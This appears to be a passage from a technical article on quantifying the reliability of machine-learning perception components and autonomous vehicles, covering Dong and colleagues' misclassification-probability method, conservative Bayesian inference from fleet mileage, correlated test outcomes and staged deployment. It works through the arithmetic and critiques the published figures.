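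The overall estimate after weighting is again 0.653, with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. Part of this increase comes from the method, which gives each situation its own prior, so dividing the same data into more situations raises the uncertainty even if the detector works equally well in all of them. More situations also leave less data for each. Ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most of them with no data. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations hierarchically. They also note that the method never discounts old observations, even if the detector's performance has since changed.

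### How far to trust a measured error rate

Some evidence is about the quality of a measurement rather than the component's errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) also uses Subjective Logic to decide whether test results show that a component meets a quantitative requirement. It expresses what is known about the component and about the evidence as separate opinions, each with its own uncertainty, and combines them to find how much confidence the evidence justifies in the claim that the component meets its requirement.

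Herd and Burton's *Can you trust your ML metrics?* treats a metric such as recall as primary evidence and adjusts it using secondary evidence, such as the size of the test sample and the model's calibration (how well its confidence scores match how often it is right). In a worked example from Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a network has a measured recall of 98%. The conservative estimate is 96%, which falls to about 95% when uncertainty about calibration is included.

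Measured in misses, the change is from 2% to 5%, which is large enough to decide whether a component passes. But the last percentage point is harder to interpret than the deductions made by Kläs and colleagues. A wrong label can hide a miss, so its effect on the count is clear, whereas poor calibration does not by itself make a detector miss more vehicles. The lower figure therefore expresses reduced trust in the measurement and does not predict how many vehicles the detector will miss. Engineers can use it to compare evidence of different quality but should not enter it in a fault tree as a failure probability without further justification.

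Few engineers use such methods yet. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) reports that the main concern is the extra effort, combined with too little guidance on how to create and interpret the numbers.

### A proposed certificate for 10⁻⁹ failures per hour

In April 2026, Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), proposed a certificate for neural networks in two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then tests the network against both, without needing access to its internal structure. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation, taken from aviation. They divide the target among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

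$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i) \le 10^{-9}$$

The weight $\omega_i$ describes how often condition $i$ occurs. To estimate the failure probability, the developer takes images that the network classifies correctly, alters them at random to imitate the condition, and calculates how often the alteration would cause an error.

The two sides of this formula have different units, since the target is a rate per hour and the test gives a probability per altered image. The weights do not convert one into the other, because sensor noise, which is always present, has a weight of 1. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 images per hour, so a network with an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would make 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, 36,000 times the target. A single wrong image rarely causes a collision, so the true rate of dangerous failures could be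 much lower, but the proposal includes no step for calculating it. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had already listed the relation between the two fields' notions of probability as an open issue.

Testing only correctly classified images is a more serious problem, because the test excludes every pedestrian the network missed. A network that misses 5% of pedestrians in unaltered images could therefore receive a certificate for 10⁻⁹ if alterations almost never change its correct answers.

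The required sample size also makes the target unreachable. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a measured average can be from the true one. They acknowledge that it is conservative, but they do not calculate the sample it would require here. For a margin $t$ and an error probability $\alpha$, it requires:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

At 99% confidence, a margin of 10⁻⁹ takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which a computer processing a million images per second would need more than 70,000 years to get through. A direct test with no failures would take 4.6 billion independent photographs of pedestrians, which is still far too many. The robustness calculation for each image cannot compensate for having fewer images, because it fits a normal distribution to the network's scores and extrapolates to much rarer errors. In the validation studies that Levy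 and Perl cite, its results were within 1 percentage point of the exact values, which is accurate enough for many purposes but ten million times coarser than 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it. Two parts of the proposal are still worth adopting. The authority publishes the limit before the test, so a developer cannot adjust it to fit the result. A materially updated network also has to pass again. To make the rest usable, engineers would have to include the images the network gets wrong and measure failures per encounter. If a car met a pedestrian who required emergency braking once every 50 hours, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would correspond to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter. Showing that rate directly with 95% confidence would take 60 million encounters without a failure.

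## Estimating misclassification from usage data and robustness tests

In a direct test, engineers learn only whether the classifier gets each labelled image right. They can learn more by also testing slightly altered copies of the image. Dong and colleagues combine such tests with data on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Their reliability assessment model estimates a classifier's pmi, the probability that it is wrong on the next input drawn from that profile.

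Tests with altered copies of an input measure robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the classifier's output. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust but useless, so Dong and colleagues measure astuteness, which is how often the output near an input is correct as well as stable.

### Four steps from cells to an error rate

Dividing all possible inputs into $m$ small cells turns the integral that defines the pmi into a sum:

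$$\text{pmi} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's error rate within that cell.

The weights matter because error rates vary widely between conditions. Suppose that 70% of an underwater robot's images show clear water, 25% murky water and 5% very murky water, and that its classifier gets 0.1%, 1% and 20% of these wrong, respectively. The pmi is 1.3%, whereas the unweighted average of the three error rates is 7%. Three quarters of the pmi comes from the very murky water.

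The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every recorded input and averages the bumps. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's size, gives $\mathrm{Op}_i$.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the classifier's errors to estimate $\lambda_i$.
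4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and combine the uncertainties.

For the last step, Dong and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent. With $\mathbb{E}$ for an estimate and $\mathbb{V}$ for its variance, the variance of the result is:

$$\mathbb{V}[\text{pmi}] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[\mathrm{Op}_i]$$

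The upper confidence bound is the estimate plus a multiple of the square root of this variance. For 97.5% confidence, the multiple is 1.96.

The right cell size depends on r-separation, which means that inputs of different classes are at least a distance $2r$ apart. Earlier researchers found that this held in the image datasets they examined, where they measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. If it holds for all inputs, a small enough cell cannot contain two classes. Nobody knows the true $r$, so Dong and colleagues estimate it from the closest pair of data points with different labels.

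To count errors in a cell, engineers also need its correct label. If the labelled data points in the cell all share a label, they use that one. If the points have different labels, Dong and colleagues cautiously assume that the classifier is always wrong in that cell. Most cells contain no data points. For these, they run the classifier on random inputs from the cell and take the majority label as correct.

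### A test case with two input values

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem that Siemens set for a student competition in 2021. Each input is a point in a square, given as two numbers between 0 and 1. An assessor secretly chooses which part of the square is red and how likely points are to fall in each place, then hands out a sample of labelled points. The competitor trains a classifier to tell red from green and must give an upper bound on its probability of misclassifying the next point. Calling a red point green is the dangerous error, like driving through a red light, but Dong and colleagues count errors in both directions.

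The closest red and green points in their data are 0.004013 apart, so the cells are 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The estimated pmi is 0.004891, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899.

Siemens suggests that a misclassification probability of 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for safety-related applications, so this classifier would miss that target by a factor of almost five. None of the 32 entries in the competition had a theoretical argument that met this target. More than half of the classifiers did worse on new data than their makers had estimated.

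The paper reports a variance of 0.000004 for the estimate, but this must be the standard deviation. Adding 1.96 × 0.000004 to 0.004891 gives the reported bound of 0.004899. If 0.000004 were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.002 and the bound would be 0.0088. The figures for two other datasets are also consistent with the reported variance being a standard deviation.

### Why the estimate is lower than the test error

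On a separate test set, the same classifier was wrong on 1.8% of the points, 3.7 times the estimated pmi. For a requirement of 1%, the classifier would pass by one measure and fail by the other. Dong and colleagues also tried the method on sparser and denser artificial data:

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated pmi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
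| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

They take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust, and they describe the pmi estimate as more informative than the test error because it includes both robustness and the operational profile. But the pmi is the share of inputs in use that the classifier gets wrong. If the test points represent the operational profile, the test error estimates the same probability, so robustness cannot explain why the two estimates differ by a factor of 3.7.

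Chance could explain it if the test set was very small. Dong and colleagues do not state its size, but the printed error rate sets a minimum. The smallest test set in which an error rate can round to 0.0180 has 111 points, two of them wrong. The last column shows how likely at least that many errors would be if the pmi really were 0.004891:

| Test points | Errors | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 10% |
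| 222 | 4 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.0004% |

A test set of 111 points would be unusually small, because the printed training error of 0.0005 implies at least 1,800 training points. For the sparse data, chance is an unlikely explanation whatever the size of the test set. Even with 25 points, the smallest test set that fits an error of 0.0800, the probability of two or more errors would be 1.8%.

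The labels of the empty cells are a more likely explanation. Even with 5,000 data points, at least 92% of the 62,500 cells would be empty. If the classifier is wrong everywhere in an empty cell, the majority vote makes its wrong answer the "correct" label, and the cell's recorded error rate is zero.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. All points above a height of 0.5 are red, all points below it are green, and every point is equally likely. One classifier draws its boundary at 0.501 and is wrong on 0.1% of points. Another draws it at 0.517 and is wrong on 1.7%. If all the cells near the boundary are empty, the estimated pmi is 0.1% for both classifiers, because the votes reveal errors only in the row of 250 cells that the classifier's own boundary passes through. The second classifier is wrong throughout the 1,000 cells between the true boundary and that row, but the method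 records no errors in them.

In the Siemens problem, wrong votes in cells that account for 1.3% of use would be enough to explain the gap between the estimate of 0.0049 and the test error of 0.0180. This explanation also fits the table, where the gap is largest where the data are sparsest. It is only an inference, however, and an unrepresentative test set could produce a similar gap. Someone with the data could quickly check whether the method mislabelled the cells that contain the misclassified test points.

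People could check for wrong votes by labelling a sample of the empty cells. To show with 95% confidence that wrong votes affect less than 0.1% of use, they would have to label about 3,000 inputs drawn from the operational profile and find no wrong vote. They could use the same labels to test the classifier directly. So robustness tests save no labelling when the concern is that a classifier is consistently wrong, though they can find places where its answer is unstable.

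### Sampling regions around images

Cells cannot cover all possible images. The underwater robot's camera images have 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. With cells of the size that Dong and colleagues choose for this robot, the number of cells would itself have about 180,000 digits. They therefore examine only a sample of regions around recorded images:

1. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and reconstructs it, reduces each image to a few numbers. For the underwater robot, there are eight.
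2. Kernel density estimation on these compressed images shows how common each kind of image is.
3. The autoencoder turns each compressed image back into a full image, which is slightly blurred. The region to test consists of all images that differ from it by no more than a fixed amount in any pixel value.
4. The engineers pick $k$ regions at random, estimate the error rate $\lambda_i$ in each, and calculate the average weighted by how common each image is:

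$$\text{pmi} \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Errors within a region can be so rare that random sampling never finds one. Dong and colleagues therefore use adaptive multilevel splitting, which works in stages. Each stage keeps the sampled images closest to being misclassified and draws new samples from them. If each stage keeps one in ten images and errors appear after ten stages, the probability of an error is about 10⁻¹⁰. For the region around one handwritten digit, they report an error probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. A camera taking ten images per second would need about five billion years to record one such error, so no one could check this figure by observation.

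Weighting regions by density in the last step can cause a systematic error because it counts usage twice. The method assumes that the recorded images represent the operational profile, with common situations appearing more often, so regions picked at random from them already reflect usage.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded images are of a common kind, with a 0.1% error rate, and 100 are of a rare kind, with a 5% error rate. The pmi is 0.59%. If each common image also gets nine times the weight of each rare one, the formula gives 0.16%. These weights would be appropriate if the engineers had deliberately collected equal numbers of both kinds.

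For the robots, Dong and colleagues define an input as the first image in which an object comes into view. This avoids treating successive video frames as independent, but it also means the pmi does not cover later frames, in which the robot must track the object as it approaches. They leave tracking, object position and detection timing for future work.

### Results for images and robots

Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images altered to provoke errors. They used two public datasets, MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs:

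| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated pmi by more than two thirds, probably because the pmi estimate uses noisy images and the test set uses clean ones. In the CIFAR-10 regions, each pixel value may change by up to 0.1, and the average change in a randomly drawn image is 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this noise is visible in nearly all the images used for the pmi estimate. A builder whose camera delivers clean images should expect an error rate closer to the test error and would do better with ordinary training.

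The MNIST estimates are also puzzling because the estimated pmi is only a fiftieth of the test error for ordinary training and about a 120th for adversarial training. Counting usage twice could explain part of the difference, since Dong and colleagues report that the weights for MNIST were very uneven. Training images could explain another part. Each estimate uses 70,000 sampled regions, the size of the whole dataset, and the network was trained on 60,000 of the dataset's images.

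The simulated underwater robot's classifier is part of a YOLOv3 object detector that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the robot's docking cage. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. Mean average precision ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. The score for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71, which would matter for a robot that has to dock by itself.

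Dong and colleagues also tested a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The loss varied widely between signs. On test images, the score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52, while the score for cross signs hardly changed. They describe reliability as "generalisability × robustness" and conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can make a detector less reliable overall, even if it has become more robust.

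Dong and colleagues also checked the method against plain random sampling on CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method's estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 random samples, and when the alterations were tiny, it found rare errors much more easily than random sampling did. This supports the sampling technique but provides little evidence on whether the labels or the usage data are right.

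### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues list their assumptions openly and suggest how to relax most of them:

| Assumption | Their reply to doubts |
|---|---|
| 1. Different classes are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | Keep measuring it as labelled data arrive, and redo the cells if it changes |
| 2. The dataset represents the operational profile | Reweight it or add simulated data; update the profile in operation |
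| 3. A small enough cell has only one correct label | Follows from the first; count mixed cells as always wrong |
| 4. The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | Look for regions where it fails badly, or pay people to label them |
| 5. All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Use a distribution of natural variations where evidence supports one |
| 6. The estimates for usage and error rates are independent | Hard to justify but common in such models; Bayesian methods may help |
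| 7. For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling regions | Reasonable if the other estimates are good and the sample is a small part of the dataset |

The Siemens problem does not clearly satisfy the first assumption. Siemens promises that the red and green areas do not overlap, but they can still touch, which would allow points of different colours to be arbitrarily close together. The closest such pair is 0.0044 apart in the sparse artificial data and 0.0020 apart in the dense data. These are different datasets, but adding points usually brings the closest pair closer, so the measured distance depends partly on the amount of data. On CIFAR-10 images, Dong and colleagues test regions with a radius of 0.1, just below the estimated limit of 0.106.

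The second assumption is often false for training data, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, because developers usually collect similar numbers of images for each class. Their proposed correction is practical because estimating the operational profile takes only unlabelled recordings, which a fleet can supply cheaply. If a car moves from open roads to a city with long tunnels, engineers can update the weights without labelling new images, provided they already have reliable error rates for tunnels.

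The fourth assumption is too weak when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so a classifier that gives the correct label for 15% of a cell and the same wrong label for 60% of it beats random guessing. The majority vote would still choose the wrong label, and the method would record an error rate of 40% instead of 85%.

Dong and colleagues defend the fifth assumption by suggesting that very similar inputs differ only by noise. But a change in lighting alters many pixels together, and a passing shadow darkens one side of an object. Random changes to individual pixels rarely look like either, so a detector could be reliable under such noise and still fail when the sun is low.

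The sixth assumption makes the uncertainty look too small. In the Siemens problem, each bump in the density estimate has a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in the estimated usage affects many neighbouring cells in the same way. If 900 cells contribute equally to the pmi and their errors all go in the same direction, the standard deviation is 30 times the value for independent errors. That would raise the upper bound from 0.0049 to 0.0051, still far below the test error.

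Dong and colleagues say the seventh assumption holds when the sample is much smaller than the dataset, but their MNIST sample of 70,000 regions is as large as the dataset. The variance formula for images also does not account for uneven weights. If 1% of the regions carry 90% of the weight, 70,000 regions contain about as much information as 860 equally weighted ones, and the confidence interval should be about nine times as wide.

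### What the confidence bound leaves out

In the Siemens problem, the upper bound is 0.000008 above the estimate, but the test error differs from the estimate by 0.013, about 1,600 times as much. The test error can fall this far from the estimate because the variance formula covers only the random error of the density and error-rate estimates, and takes the cell labels and all other assumptions as given. Drawing more random inputs from each cell would bring the bound closer to the same estimate, even if that estimate were wrong.

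A safety case that uses this method should therefore show how the result changes with the assumptions. Engineers could recalculate the pmi with smaller cells, with realistic lighting changes instead of random noise, and with human labels for a sample of empty cells. If the results range from 0.5% to 2%, that range describes what they know better than a bound of 0.4899%. They should also report the error on fresh, representative test data. If that error exceeds the estimated pmi by more than chance can explain, it is the safer figure to use in a fault tree until someone finds the cause.

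The cell-wise results are useful even if the total is unreliable. They show developers in which cells small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer, and the weights show which of these cells are most common in use. Developers can then focus retraining on inputs that are both fragile and common.

### Newer work on robustness and usage

The ground robot lost accuracy because its network was trained for the worst case, to withstand every small change to an image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise, first published in 2022, called probabilistically robust learning, which requires the network to be right for all but a small proportion of these changes. In both theory and experiments, this method lost less accuracy than worst-case training. Its aim is also closer to that of a safety requirement, which usually limits how often a component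 fails rather than demanding that it never does. *PRBench* (2025) provides a standardised benchmark for comparing networks on this kind of robustness.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (November 2026) presents a method for assessing groups of AI agents built on language models. To avoid the problem of empty cells, the assessor divides tasks into a modest number of categories using features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. The assessor estimates each agent's failure probability in each category from test outcomes, so the system's majority answer does not have to be treated as correct. The assessor then combines these probabilities according to how the agents work together, much as in a fault tree, and weights the categories by how often they occur in use.

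The method also allows for doubt about the usage figures themselves. When a usage log is short, any single prior belief about usage is hard to defend. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which considers all possible priors of a fixed total weight $s$. If $m_k$ of $M$ recorded inputs belong to group $k$, that group's expected share of use lies between:

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

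The same calculation works for a car. Suppose 5 of 100 recorded images come from tunnels, and a detector errs on 0.1% of images in the open and 1% in tunnels. With $s = 2$, the expected share of tunnel images is between 4.9% and 6.9%, which gives a pmi between 0.14% and 0.16%. If none of the 100 images came from tunnels, the upper limit on their expected share would still be 2%, so the calculation still includes a situation missing from the log.

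This range reflects only the choice of prior. The sample of 100 images is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share of tunnel images runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. At the upper end, the pmi would be 0.20%. A longer log narrows both ranges, as long as the car keeps driving in the same places.

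## Using operating experience and prior evidence

Component tests cover only what engineers thought to test. Driving the finished car exposes it to hazards and combinations of failures that nobody listed. But driving alone cannot show that very rare harm is rare enough, as Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993. By the usual sample-size rule, showing that an aircraft meets civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many hours.

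Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that regulators have responded in different ways. For design faults, Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice and require no statistics. The British nuclear regulator wants both that evidence and independent checks, including statistical testing.

### What fleet mileage can show

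American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. According to Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, 100 vehicles averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If deaths do occur, RAND's method requires about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers.

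The largest driverless fleet is approaching the smaller figure. In 2026, Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. Average American drivers would have about two deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had none, the 95% upper limit on their death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, 38% above the human rate. Injury crashes are much more common, so mileage of this size can support claims about them, such as the 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. That claim covers the software versions and cities in the data, and extending it to others requires a further argument.

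Companies also count disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) consider this count useful for planning tests but potentially dangerous as a measure of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may take over less often even when they should.

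### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers know something about a car before it drives on public roads, and Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the mileage. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts they can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to the RAND problem:

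1. The assessor states a partial belief. In the example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car causes at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate.
2. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief, because it leaves open how the probability is spread on either side of that value.
3. Each of them gives a different confidence after the same test result. A theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.
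4. The assessor updates this worst prior with the test result. Any other prior that fits the belief would give at least as much confidence.

After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is at most $p$ is:

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

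Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate in the prior belief and $\theta$ is the confidence in it. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 75% | 171 million |
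| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

A prior confidence of 50% leads to almost the same mileage as RAND's calculation. At 95%, the claim needs no driving and rests entirely on the prior. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving. The table supports this conclusion, since the whole reduction in mileage comes from prior knowledge.

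The required mileage depends more on the assessor's confidence in the prior claim than on how safe the car is claimed to be. Weakening the claim to ten times safer than human drivers, at 90% confidence, raises the requirement from 69 to 76 million miles. An assessor should therefore argue for the more modest claim, because it is easier to defend. However, no amount of driving can then support a claim stronger than the prior belief, because the worst-case prior gives no probability to the car being safer than that.

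### The effect of one death

With the same 90% belief, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for a standard calculation without a prior.

Much of this increase comes from the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile that Zhao and colleagues assumed, to allow for events such as tyre failures that even perfect software cannot prevent. The limit has no effect while there are no deaths. After a death, the safe car's death rate in the worst prior drops from 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile to this limit. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so the one that occurred is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

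Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so 10⁻¹⁵ corresponds to about one unavoidable death nationwide every 300 years. That rate is far too low to account for tyre and engine failures. A limit of 10⁻¹¹ would reduce the requirement to about 710 million miles. Zhao and colleagues say the limit should come from accident statistics, and finding them is clearly worth the effort.

### What could justify the prior

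Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, verification of safety subsystems and the record of similar systems as sources of prior evidence. The component evidence from earlier steps could also serve. Suppose that engineers divide a budget of half the human death rate among the hazards, and that three perception channels each pass their tests with 95% confidence. The engineers also have 5% doubt about whether the channels fail independently enough, and another 5% about whether the list of hazards is complete. The five doubts add up to 25%, which leaves 75% confidence that the car is twice as safe as human drivers.

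With that prior, the formula gives 339 million miles, more than RAND's calculation without a prior. This use of the formula also treats a test passed at 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the component meets its limit, which such a test does not establish. Component evidence reduces the required driving only if components perform much better than their limits or the doubts about the argument are small. At 90% confidence in the same twofold improvement, the formula would require 137 million miles.

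A simple safety subsystem without machine learning could provide stronger grounds, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues object that dangerous situations may be hard for a monitor to detect, and that its effectiveness depends on the particular car it monitors. Their objection is convincing for a checker that has to perceive other vehicles. It is weaker for a steering limiter, though that addresses only a few of the hazards.

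The record of earlier systems is a useful check on overconfidence. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and verification. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments were badly wrong.

Strigini (2025) shows how such doubt dominates the risk. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of:

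$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

Halving the share of bad models would halve this figure, but making the good ones ten times safer would hardly change it. The estimated risk falls quickly over the first accident-free flights, because a model with an accident probability of 10⁻² per flight is unlikely to complete even 500 flights without an accident.

### When tests are not independent

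All these calculations treat each mile as independent of the one before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a model for assessors who doubt this assumption. It adds one unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The assessor states how likely the outcomes are to be positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to cluster.

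In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor instead gives a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the 99% confidence bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

This happens because successes cannot rule out perfectly correlated outcomes, where the software either passes every test or fails every test. Software with a failure probability slightly above the limit would then almost certainly pass them all, however many there were. In practice, outcomes might be correlated because the tests are all easy or because the people running them don't notice failures.

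The same method can be applied to Zhao and colleagues' car, with 90% prior confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows the confidence that it is at least as safe as they are:

| Miles without a death | No doubt about independence | 1% probability of correlation | 5% probability of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 95.0% | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| 275 million | 99.4% | 98.4% | 94.3% |
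| 620 million | 99.99% | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| 10 billion | Almost 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| 50 billion | Almost 100% | 27.9% | 7.2% |

With a 5% probability of correlation, confidence never reaches 95%. It eventually falls because a car with 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile would have about five deaths in 50 billion miles. If there are none, a fault in the evidence becomes the more likely explanation. The fall is of little practical concern at today's mileages, but the limit on confidence is a concern because even a small doubt about independence can make the target unreachable.

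A few failures can remove this ceiling on confidence, because a failure followed by a long run of successes rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach 100%. But each failure also greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor initially considered correlation too likely, no number of successes helps.

A crash therefore doesn't make a safety claim easier to support, but a test in which nothing ever goes wrong needs an explanation. Engineers can look for that explanation without waiting for a crash. They can feed known failures into the recording system to see whether it catches them, and check whether the test situations are as difficult as those in ordinary use.

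### Logs that do not record the type of error

Some logs record that a safety monitor made an error but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad quantify the false optimism that such logs can cause.

In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor errs in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and assumes that each kind of error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes decisions without an error until the assessor is 95% confident that it meets some limit, and then it makes one error. They calculate how many further correct decisions would restore that 95% confidence.

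After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10¹³ more, while an assessor with the coarse log appears to need only about 10¹⁰. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive themselves for 200 hours a year and check ten paths per second would take about 14 years to make 10¹³ decisions and about five days to make 10¹⁰.

Although both assessors use the least favourable prior, this guarantees a conservative result only for the data each one receives, so the coarse log is not necessarily safe to use. If the detailed log shows a false alarm, the worst prior includes a good monitor whose rare errors are nearly all missed dangers. Such a monitor would be very unlikely to give a false alarm, so the false alarm counts heavily against the monitor being good. The coarse log shows only that some error occurred, which is far more likely with the same monitor and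 so counts less against it.

The result also depends on the minimum probability for each kind of error. If the assessor can justify only a minimum for the two combined, one error of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and later successes cannot restore it. Until an error occurs, all the assessors reach the same result, so the weakness of a coarse log may go unnoticed.

If a log counts errors without recording their type, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor repeat the calculation for every possible split between missed dangers and false alarms, then use the lowest resulting confidence. Two errors, for example, could be two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each. Recording the type from the start is better because it also lets engineers compare each type with its own limit. But the calculation does not account for mistakes in judging whether an intervention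 was necessary.

### Staged deployment

Developers usually start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly the fleet may grow. They replace the claim about a failure rate with the more limited claim that the fleet will probably have no accident during the next stage of operation.

The simplest version starts with a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. Again, the method uses the worst prior that fits. The amount of future operation it covers, called the confidence horizon, is a multiple of the operation already completed without an accident:

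| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Horizon for 95% confidence of no accident |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past operation |
| 75% | 0.6 times |
| 82% | Equal to past operation |
| 92% | 5 times |
| 93% | 10 times |

The calendar time this represents depends on how fast the fleet grows. In one example, five vehicles for a restricted site run for 24 months without an accident, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With a prior of 92%, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months. The same five vehicles could operate for another ten years. If the manufacturer instead adds ten vehicles a month, they use up the 600 vehicle-months in $t$ months, where:

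$$5t + 5t^2 = 600 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 10$$

Adding only three vehicles a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. Either way, the horizon grows again as the larger fleet accumulates experience.

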